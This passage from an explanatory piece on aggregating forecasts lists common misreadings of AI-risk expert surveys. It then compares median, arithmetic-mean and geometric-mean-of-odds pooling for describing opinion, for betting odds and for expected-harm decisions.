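- A probability has become a share of people. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns that a median of 5% does not mean that about 5% of people expect extremely bad outcomes. Field seems to make a similar mistake about dates, writing that "10% answered 2026" where the survey's figure was probably the year in which the pooled forecast reached 10%.
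- "At least 10%" has become "more than 10%". Field's summary of ESPAI makes this change.
- The writer calls a pooled date the median without saying what it is the median of. Sarma and colleagues say that the survey "puts the median at 2047". That is the year in which the mean of the respondents' curves reaches 50%, and the median respondent's own date could be different.
- The deadline, the condition or part of the event is missing, as when "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" becomes "extinction".
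- The summary gives a margin of error but says nothing about how far respondents differed.
- It presents answers to different questions, or from different groups, as a change in opinion over time.

None of these mistakes shows that the survey itself was poor. The remedy is to find the original question and its table of results.

### Defaults for three purposes

The best default for describing opinion is the median with the range of the middle half of answers, without extremizing. A few extreme answers can't move the median far, and its meaning is easy to understand: half of the respondents gave that figure or less. The mean and one threshold statistic should be reported with it, because the median doesn't show how worried the upper half is. If the answers form separate clusters, each cluster should have its own median.

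For betting odds, the geometric mean of odds is a better default if the analyst has checked the answers near 0% and 100%. It did best in tests on resolved questions, and it works directly with odds. For the ten invented answers, it gives odds of about 16 to 1 against the event, while the arithmetic mean gives 4.4 to 1. If the same forecasters have a record on similar questions, the analyst can use it to fit an extremizing factor and a starting probability. This suits questions such as next year's benchmark scores. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so for that question the odds only express a belief.

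Expected harm is an event's probability multiplied by the damage it would do. If the analyst treats each respondent as equally likely to have the right probability, the default should be the arithmetic mean, because averaging the ten expected harms gives the same result as multiplying the damage by the mean probability. For damage of £1 billion, the mean of the ten answers gives an expected harm of £184 million. The median would give £50 million, but it ignores how high the highest answers are.

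The arithmetic mean also depends heavily on those answers. Leaving out respondent J, who said 90%, lowers the expected harm to £104 million. An analyst who treats the answers as partial evidence, rather than as rival estimates, one of which is right, should also report the expected harm using the geometric mean of odds, which is £58 million.

Often the decision can be made without choosing between them. A precaution that would prevent all of the damage is worth buying if the probability of the damage exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the damage. At a cost of £20 million, the break-even probability is 2%, and every result in the first table that involves no extremizing or private evidence is above that. At £100 million, it is 10%, and the decision depends on the pooling rule. The precaution is then worth buying under the arithmetic mean and the trimmed mean, but not under the median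 or the geometric mean of odds.
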